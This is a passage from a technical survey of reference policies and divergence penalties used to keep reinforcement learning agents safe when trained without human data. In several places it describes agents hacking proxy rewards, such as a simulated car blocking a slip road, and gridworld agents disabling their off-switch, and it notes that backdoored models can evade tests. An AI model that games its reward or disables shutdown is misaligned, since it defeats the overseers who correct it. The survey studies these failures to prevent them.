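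If that figure is right, an agent can reach a very low rate of a serious harm without a human-imitating reference, which counts against any claim that safe behaviour has to come from human data. A simulator can detect every crash, so designers can train against crashes directly and measure progress over very long distances. When a harm is that easy to specify, and training includes the situations in which it happens, the reward can prevent harm that a reference policy would otherwise have to prevent.

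However, the figure comes from self-play, so the other drivers were copies of the same policy. Cornelisse and Vinitsky's unpenalised cars had a collision rate of 4% among copies of themselves and 24% among recorded human drivers. Gigaflow may not have the same weakness, since the two projects used different simulators and amounts of training, but we can't tell from the distance between incidents.

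*TerraZero* (2026) points out that Gigaflow used only synthetic maps and gave every agent the same dynamics. *Pictura* (2026) adds that the agents acted on exact information from the simulator that few, if any, real car sensors could supply. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes an attempt to build on the approach for eventual use in Tartu, Estonia. The resulting cars didn't match Gigaflow's performance, and in some respects they drove differently from people. The researchers had changed the training process, so this result doesn't show that Gigaflow failed to replicate.

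Some recent work still uses no human-imitating policy. *SHRED* (2026), for example, trains cars, pedestrians and cyclists together, with different rewards and dynamics for each. *TerraZero* argues that human references tie an agent to recorded behaviour and stop self-play from exploring beyond it. This is a real drawback when people drive badly or the recordings lack rare emergencies.

### Compatibility with people and safety

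Most of these experiments measure *compatibility*, meaning how well an agent does alongside people, whereas safety concerns the harm rate. The two overlap on the road, because a car that misjudges what other drivers expect may hit them. In board games, an agent can be incompatible with people without harming them. AlphaZero's strange chess harms nobody, and DORA's unfamiliar habits mostly lower its own score.

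Compatibility can even make an agent more dangerous. Diplodocus models human players well and uses the model to beat them. Knowing how people respond would help an agent with a harmful goal to reach it. The Diplomacy results would not reveal this danger, since they measure only supply centres and correct predictions of human moves.

A human-like agent can also be unsafe in ordinary ways. Cornelisse and Vinitsky's imitator collided in 14% of the new scenes, and a policy that a penalty kept very close to it would have collided in most of those scenes too.

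Using a frozen self-play policy as the reference for later training carries its own risk. Suppose self-play has taught cars to keep left, and they keep right only once in a million episodes. Designers then train a car for a country that drives on the right, with the usual KL penalty at β = 0.1 and a reward of 1 for keeping right and 0 for keeping left. The optimal policy under this objective keeps right about 2% of the time. A stronger penalty makes it keep right even less often, even though the reward is correct and the reference policy almost never crashed when driving among copies of itself.

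## Requirements for a from-scratch agent's reference policy, and hand-written candidates

As the example of the keep-left cars shows, designers of an agent trained from scratch need a way to judge a reference policy before they tie another policy to it. The formulas for the KL penalty lead to four requirements:

- The reference policy rarely causes harm, including in the situations that the trained agent will reach.
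- It already does useful things often enough for training to find them and make them common.
- Designers can compute the probability that it gives to any action.
- The evidence for its low harm rate doesn't come from the proxy reward.

Designers can't establish a low harm rate just by watching the reference policy's own episodes. Suppose it enters a certain situation in one episode in 10,000 and causes harm in half of those episodes, so its harm rate is one in 20,000 episodes. Suppose also that entering the situation earns a reward of 1, nothing else earns anything, and β is 0.1. The trained policy then enters the situation in 69% of its episodes and causes harm in 34%. To predict this, designers would have to start the reference policy in the situations the trained agent reaches, and they may not know what those are until they have done some training.

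Designers need the reference policy's action probabilities because the penalty uses the logarithm of π_ref for every action the agent takes. Many otherwise good candidates don't supply these probabilities. A control program usually outputs a single action, and a human operator can't say how likely he was to do something else. Designers can train a network to copy the program or the person, but the network is only an approximation. Cohen and colleagues' argument about imitators of people applies here too. A policy can match the copy exactly and still do things the original never does.

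Designers rely on the reference policy to avoid harms that the proxy reward misses, so a high proxy score is not evidence that the policy avoids them. If the reward reliably registered a harm, designers could train against that harm instead. Incident records, a mathematical proof or a simulator that detects the harm directly would be better evidence.

Designers can easily lower a reference policy's harm rate in a way that also reduces its coverage. For example, a reference policy might do something useful in one episode in 100 and something harmful in one in 10,000. Both earn a proxy reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. To make the policy more cautious, the designers let it act in only one episode in 10,000 and do nothing in the rest. The table shows the optimal policy under a KL penalty for each version.

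| Reference policy | R/β | Useful episodes | Harmful episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 98.6% | 0.99% |
| Cautious | 10 | 2.2% | 0.022% |
| Cautious | 19.2 | 98.6% | 0.99% |

The cautious reference makes the trained policy safer but nearly useless. Weakening the penalty enough to make the policy useful again also returns the harm to its earlier level. When useful and harmful behaviour earn the same proxy reward, the outcome depends on the ratio between them in the reference policy, which here is 100 to 1 throughout. An agent that is useful in 90% of its episodes and harmful in fewer than one in a million needs a ratio of at least 900,000 to 1.

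### Doing nothing

The simplest hand-written policy does nothing. A robot would keep its motors still, and *Low impact agency* (2023) suggests that other systems could output an empty string. Writing this policy requires no human data, and its probabilities are trivial to compute.

But if the reference policy always does nothing, any other action has a reference probability of zero, so the KL divergence becomes infinite as soon as the trained policy acts. The optimal policy then does nothing, whatever the reward or β.

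To get an agent that acts at all, designers have to smooth the reference by giving the other actions some small total probability ε. If there are n other actions and they share ε equally, always taking a particular one of them at some step adds

ln(n/ε) nats,

which is at least ln(1/ε). With ε = 0.001, that is 6.9 nats for one alternative action and 9.2 nats for ten. A step on which the agent does nothing adds only about 0.001 nats.

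The penalty therefore depends on how often the agent intervenes, and hardly at all on what its interventions do. For a cleaning robot with ten possible movements, wiping a table with 100 gentle strokes adds 921 nats, while one shove that sends a vase to the floor adds 9.2. Standing still for 1,000 steps adds only about one nat, so the robot could wait until a single movement would have the largest possible effect. This gives the agent a reason to prefer a few drastic actions to many careful ones, which is close to the opposite of what the designers wanted.

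Smoothing also makes the reference policy less safe. With ε = 0.001, the policy takes at least one random action in 63% of episodes that last 1,000 steps. Reducing this to 1% of episodes requires an ε of about 0.00001, and each deliberate movement then adds 13.8 nats to the KL divergence.

In some tasks, doing nothing is dangerous. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) gives the example of a car on a highway, where doing nothing probably means a crash. The same is true if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving. A KL penalty makes this worse by discouraging the agent from steering. At β = 0.1, with ten alternatives and ε = 0.001, every correction to the wheel reduces the agent's reward by 0.92.

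### Measuring effects against inaction

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) also compares the agent with doing nothing, but it looks at what an action changes instead of how improbable it was. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose it for agents whose reward may be wrong. The designers supply some auxiliary rewards, which need not have anything to do with the task. For each auxiliary reward i, the agent learns Q_i(s, a), the most it could expect to earn on that reward after taking action a in situation s. It then loses

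λ · Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)| / Σ Q_i(s, nothing),

summed over the auxiliary rewards, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose there are three auxiliary rewards, and the agent could earn 10 on each if it did nothing now. Nudging a crate aside changes these values to 9.9, 10 and 10, which gives a penalty of 0.003λ. Pushing the crate into a corner that the agent can never get it out of changes them to 4, 10 and 7, which gives a penalty of 0.3λ. A KL penalty towards a smoothed do-nothing policy would be the same for both pushes.

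The absolute value means that the agent also loses reward for becoming *more* able to pursue the auxiliary rewards. Turner and colleagues want this because an agent that has been switched off can't earn anything. Disabling its off-switch therefore increases what it can attain, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage that.

"Doing nothing" can mean several things. If designers compare the world with its starting state, the agent has a reason to stop changes that would have happened anyway, such as the movement of a clock's hands. If they compare it with a world in which the agent had never acted, the agent may undo its own work, which *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) calls "offsetting". For example, an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts the vase back so that it breaks, as it would have without the agent. *Low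 impact agency* points out that undoing past actions can itself do harm. Turner and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step.

AUP was tested in five small gridworlds, each with a tempting side effect. In different worlds, an ordinary agent pushed a crate irreversibly into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its off-switch. The full version of AUP avoided the side effect in all five worlds, even though its 30 auxiliary rewards were random. In a simpler version, as few as five auxiliary rewards were enough.

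That simpler version, which didn't plan ahead, still disabled its off-switch. The discount factor was 0.996, so an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step spent switched on is worth 250 if the agent disables the switch now. If it does nothing, the value is 249, because it could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty therefore reflects a difference of 1 instead of 250. The full version avoided this by simulating nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world, which designers would rarely have outside a gridworld.

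These experiments are evidence that designers can make an agent cautious without any human behaviour for it to stay close to. The evidence is modest because the episodes lasted at most 20 steps and AUP has no equivalent of the cap exp(R/β) on the growth of a rare harm. Like any other comparison with inaction, AUP also has trouble with moving cars. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which still uses the method, defines the penalty against a designated baseline action. For a car, designers could in principle choose gentle braking as the baseline, though braking isn't always safe either.

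### Controllers as reference policies

For many specific tasks, engineers have written policies that work better than doing nothing, such as controllers. A controller is a program that uses a fixed rule to compute an action from measurements. An insulin pump's controller, for instance, sets each dose based on the patient's recent glucose readings.

If the action is a number, designers can smooth the controller by putting a normal distribution around its output. Suppose the output is 2 units of insulin and the standard deviation is 0.2. Always giving 2.4 units adds 2 nats per dose, and always giving 4 units adds 50. Unlike the do-nothing reference, this one penalizes large corrections much more than small ones. But always giving 1.9 units adds only about 0.13 nats per dose, and a patient who gets slightly too little insulin for long enough will develop dangerous glucose levels.

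*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies this problem and proposes a different penalty. It defines reward hacking relative to a reference policy. A proxy reward counts as reasonable if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy. The definition works for any reference, but it is a weak standard if the reference is random, because a policy that gets slightly more true reward than random behaviour doesn't count as reward hacking.

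Let G_proxy and G_true be the trained policy's gains over the reference in average proxy reward and average true reward, each measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

G_true ≥ (1/r) · ( G_proxy − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ).

Here χ² is the *chi-squared divergence* between what the two policies visit. Write μ(s, a) for the share of its time that the trained policy spends taking action a in situation s, with later steps counting for less, and μ_ref(s, a) for the reference policy's share. Then

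χ² = E[ μ(s, a) / μ_ref(s, a) ] − 1,

averaged over the trained policy's visits. The proof considers the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, which has a variance of 1 − r² under the reference policy. Its average can shift by at most its standard deviation times √χ² when the visits change.

With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. With a proxy gain of 0.5, the bound is −0.125, which doesn't guarantee an improvement. Designers can therefore avoid reward hacking by maximising the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ², provided they know roughly how well the proxy correlates with the true reward. The theorem doesn't guarantee that they will find an improvement, and Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which a better policy exists but the bound is never positive.

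KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, so it grows much faster when a policy does something the reference rarely does. Making a one-in-a-million event certain gives a KL divergence of 13.8 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about a million. A quantilizer that uses its full KL budget of 10 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 22,000. With that value as the chi-squared budget over the same episodes, training can raise the probability of a one-in-a-trillion harm to only about 0.015%, compared with 39% under the KL budget.

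Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that a penalty on actions can't give their guarantee, whatever measure of divergence it uses. Their counterexample includes a good situation and a bad one from which the agent can't return. The reference policy moves from the good situation to the bad one with a probability of 1% per step, and another policy does so with a probability of 2%. The two policies differ by only 0.004 nats per step. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the bad situation's share of the time spent in the two rises from a half to about two-thirds. The proof deals with divergence averaged over steps. The total over an episode gives a better warning, but it is still only about 0.2 nats by the time the second policy has typically entered the bad situation.

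For a language model that writes a single answer, measuring visits does not change the KL divergence, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text and the environment adds no randomness. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two measures to differ for language-model agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

### Results with five reference policies

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty on five tasks, each with its own reference policy and a flawed proxy reward:

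- In a traffic simulator, the proxy was the average speed of all cars, while the true goal was short journeys. The reference was a network that copied the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that approximates human driving.
- In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, the proxy put the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. The reference copied a hand-written controller that the simulator's designers had tuned.
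- In a pandemic simulator, the proxy left out the political cost of lockdowns. The reference copied a mixture of hand-written rules and strategies that governments had used.
- For a language model, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one stood in for the truth. The reference was a model fine-tuned on example answers.
- In a gridworld where a robot waters tomatoes, the proxy also rewarded standing in a sprinkler that made all the tomatoes look watered. The reference was an agent trained on the true reward that acted at random 10% of the time.

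The table gives the true reward, where higher is better. The figures for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
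| Language model | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 | No result |
| Tomatoes | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

Without a penalty, training produced policies that did worse than the reference policy on every task. In the traffic simulator, a car learned to stop on the slip road and block everyone behind it, which let the cars already on the highway go faster. Laidlaw and colleagues started training the traffic, glucose and pandemic policies from the reference policy, so starting from a sensible controller wasn't enough to prevent the worse results.

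The glucose results are the most relevant to an agent trained from scratch, because the reference policy came from a hand-written controller rather than from records of human behavior. With the usual KL penalty on actions, the agent did no better than the controller. With a chi-squared penalty on visits, it closed most of the gap to an agent trained on the true reward. Both agents had the same reference policy, so the difference must come from the penalty. A KL penalty on visits did almost as well, at −48.9, which suggests that measuring visits mattered more here than using chi-squared. The tomato results suggest the opposite, since KL on visits scored only 6.9.

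These figures overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report results at the strength that gave the best true reward, and designers don't know the true reward. In the traffic simulator, a chi-squared penalty a quarter as strong as the best one failed to prevent the hack. The strongest one they tried, which is at least as strong as the theorem requires for any r, scored −1.85 and still beat the reference policy. On the language model, chi-squared was also more reliable than KL. One of the five runs with a KL penalty won only 12% of comparisons with the reference policy, while every chi-squared run won about 52% or more.

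The new penalty is harder to compute. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the two policies' visits apart and use its output to estimate μ/μ_ref. But with this method, designers only have to run the reference policy, not know its action probabilities. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition of a reasonable proxy.

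Like the robustness results for the KL penalty, the theorem and the experiments concern average reward and not rare disasters.

### Falling back on a known policy

A penalty with a fixed β applies everywhere, including where designers have plenty of evidence that a change is an improvement. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) instead tie the new policy to a known one only where data are scarce. Their agent has to learn only from a fixed set of recorded experience.

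Their algorithm counts how often each action appears in each situation. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the known policy's probability for that action. It gives all the remaining probability to whichever well-tested action looks best. Suppose the known policy takes action A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time, but the records contain only two examples of C. The new policy keeps C at 20% and gives the other 80% to whichever of A and B looks better.

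Laroche and colleagues prove that the new policy is very unlikely to earn much less than the known one. But in a grid of 25 cells with four moves, guaranteeing a loss of no more than 0.1 with 95% confidence takes millions of examples of each move in each cell. Their experiments used thresholds such as 10 or 20 examples, so the case for using the algorithm in practice rests on the experimental results.

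The grid experiment used 100,000 generated datasets and measured the worst 1% of outcomes. Ordinary learning often produced terrible policies, because an action that appeared once or twice in the data could look much better than it was. The new algorithm stayed at or above the known policy's level except with a low threshold and very little data. A second experiment, with a simulated helicopter, used a partly trained reinforcement learning agent as the known policy, so it involved no human data. On average, ordinary learning made that policy worse and the new algorithm improved it. With a threshold of at least 8, the new algorithm also improved the worst 10% of runs.

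The method also helps with rare harms. If the known policy takes a harmful action once in a million times, the records will seldom contain enough examples to pass the threshold. When they don't, the new policy keeps the action at one in a million in that situation, however much reward the action seems to earn. A variant lets the new policy make rarely tested actions less common but never more common. Laroche and colleagues have no safety proof for the variant, but it was safer in most of their tests.

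But "safe" here means earning about as much reward as before, so the guarantee assumes the reward is right. If a harmful action is common in the data and earns more than the alternatives, the algorithm will make it as common as it can. The new policy may also spend more time in situations where the known policy behaves badly.

Later work relaxes two of the method's restrictions. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the sharp threshold with a limit on change that tightens as uncertainty grows. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) covers cases such as crop management, where people supervised the data collection and nobody knows the policy's probabilities. It estimates them from the data and still proves a guarantee relative to the true policy.

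### Which tasks have a trustworthy controller

Engineers can write a trustworthy controller when a task involves a few measurable quantities, they understand how each action affects those quantities, and they can say in advance what would count as a disaster. Dosing insulin and keeping a safe distance from the car in front are examples. Such controllers can build up a record of safe operation that doesn't depend on any proxy reward, but the record covers only the conditions in which they have run.

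An agent that writes software, answers email and buys things online has no comparable controller. Its actions are keystrokes or tokens, and nobody knows a rule that picks a safe and useful one in every situation. If engineers could write such a rule, they would have much less reason to train the agent. Separate controllers would help with parts of the job, but the combined policy would still need a default for everything else. If the default is to do nothing, the penalty discourages all useful work that the controllers don't cover. If the default is to act at random, the agent may delete files or spend money. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* describes designing a safe baseline as an open problem even for tasks like driving, where experts already know a good deal about safe behaviour.

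## Learned reference policies for an agent trained from scratch

If a task has no trustworthy controller, designers can train the reference policy instead. The agent could still start from random parameters and learn its skill from reward. A trained reference must meet the same requirements as a hand-written one, including a low harm rate and good coverage.

### An imitator that asks for help

An ordinary imitator averages over many guesses about how people behave, so it gives some probability to actions that people never take, and reinforcement learning can make those actions common. As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues replace the average with a minimum. They take the method from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, whose imitator chooses each action in four steps:

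1. Weight many models of the demonstrator by how well each has predicted the demonstrator's choices so far.
2. Rank the models by weight, and keep a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model above it. (This α is a small constant.)
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives it.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, ask the demonstrator to choose.

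Suppose three models remain, with weights of 60%, 30% and 10%.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Weighted average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% | 50% | 65% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 40% | 30% | 33% | 30% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| Ask for help | | | | | 20% |

Training can make action C certain at a divergence of 3.9 nats if the reference policy is the average, but the divergence is infinite if the reference is the minimum.

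The proof that this protects against the imitator's errors takes one line. If the true model of the demonstrator is among those that remain, the minimum can't exceed the true probability of any action. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so for every policy π

KL(π‖minimum) ≥ KL(π‖demonstrator).

A policy within 10 nats of this imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the real demonstrator. This is not guaranteed for an ordinary imitator. The true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial weight. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, that probability is at least 99.9%.

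The method also deals with programs that imitate people until some unprecedented event and then seek reward. Such a program would raise the probability of reward-seeking if the models' predictions were averaged, but the method takes their minimum, so the program can only lower probabilities. If it has enough weight to remain in the set when the event happens, its prediction of the next action differs from those of the models that keep imitating people, and the imitator asks for help.

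But the inequality only gives designers the guarantee they would have had with a perfect copy of the demonstrator. Training can still amplify any harm the demonstrator occasionally causes. The guarantee is strongest for things the demonstrator never does, because any policy with finite divergence from the imitator never does them either.

An agent with this reference also needs the option of handing the choice to a person. If the minimums add up to m, a policy that always acts for itself has a divergence of at least ln(1/m) at that step. This is 0.22 nats in the example, 4.6 nats when m is 1%, and infinite when no action has positive probability under every model. Cohen and colleagues therefore give the agent that option. If an unfinished episode earns nothing, the agent still has a reason to act whenever the constraint allows it.

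### How often it asks

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if q_t is the probability of asking at step t, then

E[ Σ q_t³ ] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12), summed over all time,

where |A| is the number of actions. A finite sum of cubes forces the probability of asking towards zero, but the questions never have to stop. If q_t were 1/√t, for instance, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, and the imitator would still ask about 2,000 questions in its first million steps.

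The method was tested on a fictional travel agency. The demonstrator picks restaurant features for three fussy clients, partly at random, and a client quits once the recommendations clearly stop matching his tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Only three steps in eight call for a recommendation, so it asked for help with roughly 4% of recommendations.

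The theory guarantees far less than this. The example has 17 actions, about half a million models and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. If all the models start with equal weight, the bound on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which rules out nothing in a run of 32,768 steps. A second theorem limits how likely a bad event becomes when the imitator acts in the demonstrator's place. With the same numbers, this limit is vacuous unless the demonstrator's probability of the event is below about exp(−6 × 10¹⁹). The inequality between the two KL divergences avoids this problem because it has no large constants.

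Nobody can yet run the imitator on a realistic problem, because it needs the weights of an enormous collection of models. Designers could instead train several networks and take the minimum of their predictions. Cohen and colleagues think this may be a step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover every relevant possibility. Networks trained on the same data can share a mistake, and if five of them all assign a harmful action a probability of 1%, the minimum is also 1%.

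Two assumptions would remain even with unlimited computing power. The collection must contain a correct model of the demonstrator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit is unrealistic in many settings, and designers must set α well below that model's starting weight without knowing that weight. The argument for a low harm rate is still stronger for this reference than for any other learned candidate, but no one has tested this reference with a reinforcement learning agent.

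### An adviser who avoids traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) also lets a learner ask for help, but uses the answers differently. It studies *traps*, situations that permanently lower the reward an agent can get. Suppose one button gives a reward of 1 on every step, and the other leads to a place where the reward is 0 forever. An agent that doesn't know which is which can't find out safely. Standard algorithms that explore at random eventually fall into every trap they meet.

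In her setting, the agent can hand any move to an adviser and watch what happens. The adviser has to satisfy two conditions in every situation:

- The adviser never takes an action that leads into a trap.
- The adviser takes an action that is best in the long run with a probability above some number ε.

The first condition requires the adviser's harm rate to be zero, and the second is a form of coverage. The adviser can otherwise be quite bad at the task. A person pressing buttons at random would meet both conditions if no action leads to a trap.

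The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the world and the adviser. At regular intervals, it draws one at random, according to its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. It drops hypotheses that have become very improbable. Before each move, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the adviser would never make that move here. If one does, the agent delegates to the adviser.

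Kosoy proves upper limits on the agent's average shortfall from the best policy and on the number of times it asks for help by delegating a move. If the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, the first limit falls to a tenth of its value and the second grows about tenfold.

Kosoy's agent treats the adviser's behaviour as a list of permitted moves. If the adviser makes a brilliant move once in a thousand times, the agent can make it every time without penalty, whereas each such move would add 6.9 nats to a KL penalty. This lets the agent become much better than its adviser. But real people have a harm rate above zero. If the adviser makes a disastrous move even once in a million times, that move is permitted too, and nothing in the method limits how often the agent makes it.

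The check doesn't depend on the reward, so it could also block harms that the reward misses, as long as the adviser never causes them. But if the highest reward requires harm, a careful adviser fails the second condition, and the limit on the agent's losses doesn't apply. The proofs also assume that there are finitely many situations, actions and hypotheses, and that one of the hypotheses is true.

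### Corrections from people who watch a robot

Robotics researchers already collect answers of this kind by letting a person take over the controls when a robot arm goes wrong. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) fit a reference policy to these corrections while the robot learns from reward. The robot receives 10 for completing a task and loses 0.05 on every other step.

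They begin with a limit on the divergence between the robot's policy and the human one in every situation. They then replace it with a simpler condition, partly because KL divergence has no upper bound and is hard to optimise:

distance between the two average actions ≤ κ · σ(s),

where σ(s) is the spread of people's corrections in situation s, and κ is a constant. For a reference with a normal distribution, this is close to a KL limit, which also depends on the distance in standard deviations. A second network learns how strongly to enforce the condition in each situation. Where people make nearly identical corrections, the robot has to copy them closely. Where their corrections vary, it mostly follows the reward.

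Zhao and colleagues tested the method, SiLRI, on eight tasks with real robot arms, starting from 20 demonstrations of each. They compared it with HG-Dagger, which only imitates the corrections; HIL-SERL, which mixes them into the reinforcement learning data; and ConRFT, which adds an imitation term with a fixed weight. For four tasks, they also moved the object while the robot was working. The table shows the success rates without and with this disturbance, over 15 trials per task.

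| Method | Close a bin | Push a block | Hang a knot | Pick up a spoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-Dagger | 93% / 7% | 53% / 27% | 53% / 27% | 87% / 27% |
| HIL-SERL | 93% / 33% | 27% / 20% | 0% / 0% | 47% / 27% |
| ConRFT | 100% / 47% | 47% / 27% | 0% / 0% | 87% / 60% |
| SiLRI | 100% / 93% | 67% / 47% | 100% / 53% | 87% / 80% |

SiLRI did at least as well as every other method in every column. It also closed the bin and plugged in a USB stick faster than the human operators, so a human reference didn't limit it to human speed.

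Zhao and colleagues showed what the reference contributed on the bin task by removing parts of the method. Without the imitation term, the robot became about as good but took about 13 minutes longer, so the human reference mainly made learning faster on this task. With a fixed weight, the robot learned quickly and then got worse as more poor corrections came in. Without the reward, it did much worse.

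Corrections are in one way better evidence than ordinary demonstrations, because people make them in the situations the learning robot gets into, where a reference policy needs to be reliable. But the experiments measured success and speed, not harm. For safety, Zhao and colleagues set hard limits on how far the arm could move and kept a person at the controls.

The rule for loosening the limit could also loosen it in dangerous situations. People's corrections may vary because several actions work equally well or because the situation is difficult and dangerous, and SiLRI gives the reward more influence in both cases. The pessimistic imitator would ask for help if its models disagreed. Where nobody has made a correction, σ(s) is only the network's estimate, and Rudner and colleagues found that such estimates can be far too confident.

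### Policies cloned from recordings

Designers who can't keep a person on hand can train an imitator on recordings and freeze it. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) shows that, in the settings it analyses, a KL penalty towards the imitator makes the upper limit on the number of episodes the agent needs inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations. Ten times as many demonstrations cut that limit to about a tenth, provided the demonstrators are nearly optimal.

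For a finite number of situations, the imitator has a simple formula:

π_ref(a|s) = (times demonstrators took a in s + 1) / (times they visited s + |A|).

Suppose an agent has ten actions, and the demonstrators visited a situation 990 times and always took the same action. The imitator then gives each of the other nine actions a probability of 0.1%, so choosing one adds 6.9 nats to the penalty. In a situation that no demonstrator visited, it gives every action 10%, and any choice adds 2.3 nats. The reference policy is uniform there, so the penalty becomes an entropy bonus.

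The theorem about the imitator's accuracy limits only KL(demonstrators‖imitator), so training can still amplify actions that people never take. More data lowers the imitator's probability of taking these actions only slowly. After about a million visits to one situation, each such action still has a probability of one in a million.

Dreamer 4, the Minecraft agent that found diamonds without playing the game during training, uses a cloned reference at much larger scale. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, the system first learns to predict what happens next in recorded videos, then learns to imitate the recorded players' actions and predict rewards. Finally, it improves its policy by reinforcement learning on imagined episodes, with a frozen copy of the imitator as the reference. The objective includes KL(trained‖imitator), averaged over the imagined situations,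 with a weight of 0.3.

This weight is larger than the 0.0001 that NVIDIA and Diplodocus used, but the two aren't comparable because Dreamer 4's algorithm uses only whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, not by how much. The weight therefore isn't measured in units of reward, and the cap exp(R/β) doesn't apply. At any one step, a huge overestimate of an action's value shifts the policy no more than a small one does, which is a protection similar to a quantilizer's.

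A small average divergence per action can also add up to a large total over an episode. Getting a diamond takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, so a divergence of 0.01 nats per action would total more than 200 nats.

An agent that trains in imagination can't break anything while it learns. For this reason, the paper recommends learning from recordings for robots, which can be unsafe to run when only partly trained. But the agent then depends on predictions that are likely to be least reliable where the recordings are sparse. Dreamer 4 starts every imagined episode from a recorded situation, which helps keep the agent close to what the recordings cover, and the KL penalty also helps with this.

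### A language model with an instruction

A language model can supply a reference policy without any recordings of the task. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023) gives a language model an instruction and a short description of the current situation, and turns the model's answers into probabilities for the available actions. A separate agent then learns from reward with standard algorithms such as PPO, while staying close to these probabilities.

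The experiments used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and can give only limited hints. As in Diplomacy, different groups can develop different conventions that work equally well. Agents given different instructions learned to play in clearly different ways but about equally well. People also coordinated better with an agent when they knew its instruction.

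Using a language model as the reference policy addresses the problem that DORA had with human players. When two conventions earn the same score, the reference policy determines which one the agent learns, and even a mild preference is enough. If the language model gives one convention 80% probability and the other 20% at each of 20 moves, and mixing the two scores badly, the odds in favour of the first are 4²⁰ to one, or about a trillion to one.

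The method also lets designers describe the reference in words, so they could ask for caution as well as a style of play. Whether they would get it depends on the language model, which itself imitates human text and may misjudge an unfamiliar situation. Designers also have to describe the situation in words and list the possible actions, which is easy in Hanabi but hard for a robot hand. The Hanabi results support using instructions to choose conventions, but they provide little evidence about rare harms.

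### A tested checkpoint of the agent itself

If designers want no human data, they can freeze a copy of the agent during training, test it, and adopt it as the next reference only if it passes. If they repeatedly replace the reference without testing, a rare harm can grow without limit. Tests can prevent this for any harm they can detect.

If N test episodes contain no harm, the 95% confidence limit of 3/N and the cap on the multiplier together give, after the next round of training,

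harm rate ≤ (3/N) · exp(R/β).

Designers can use this to choose β. Suppose they can run 100,000 test episodes and will accept a harm rate of 1% during training in a simulator. If the tests find no harm, the multiplier has to stay below about 333, so R/β can be at most 5.8. If they then run as many tests on the new policy and again find no harm, the limit on the harm rate returns to 3 in 100,000 and they can start another round of training.

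This schedule still lets the agent learn a great deal. If a task requires twenty exact actions, each chosen from ten options, a uniform policy succeeds with probability 10⁻²⁰. Eight rounds, each with a multiplier of 333, could in principle make success common, although the agent still has to find the right actions. A single round with the same penalty would leave the task practically impossible.

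The tests have to meet several conditions, however:

- They must cover the situations that the *next* policy will reach. If 100,000 test episodes that start in a dangerous situation show no harm, the rate within that situation is below about 3 in 100,000, however often the next policy enters it.
- They must recognise the harm when it occurs. A test that counts crashes reveals nothing about stolen passwords.
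- They must stay separate from training. If designers keep adjusting the agent until it passes, the test becomes another proxy reward.
- They must be strict enough for repeated use. With eight rounds at 95% confidence each, the chance that at least one test misleads the designers can be as high as 34%.

Testing can't detect a policy that behaves well until it meets a trigger missing from the tests, as backdoored language models do. Bounds that are adequate in a simulator are also much too weak for deployment. To keep the probability of a serious harm below one in a million after a round with a multiplier of 333, designers would need about a billion harm-free episodes, each a fair sample of real use. A driving simulator could supply them, but for an agent that deals with people, each realistic episode might take hours of someone's time.

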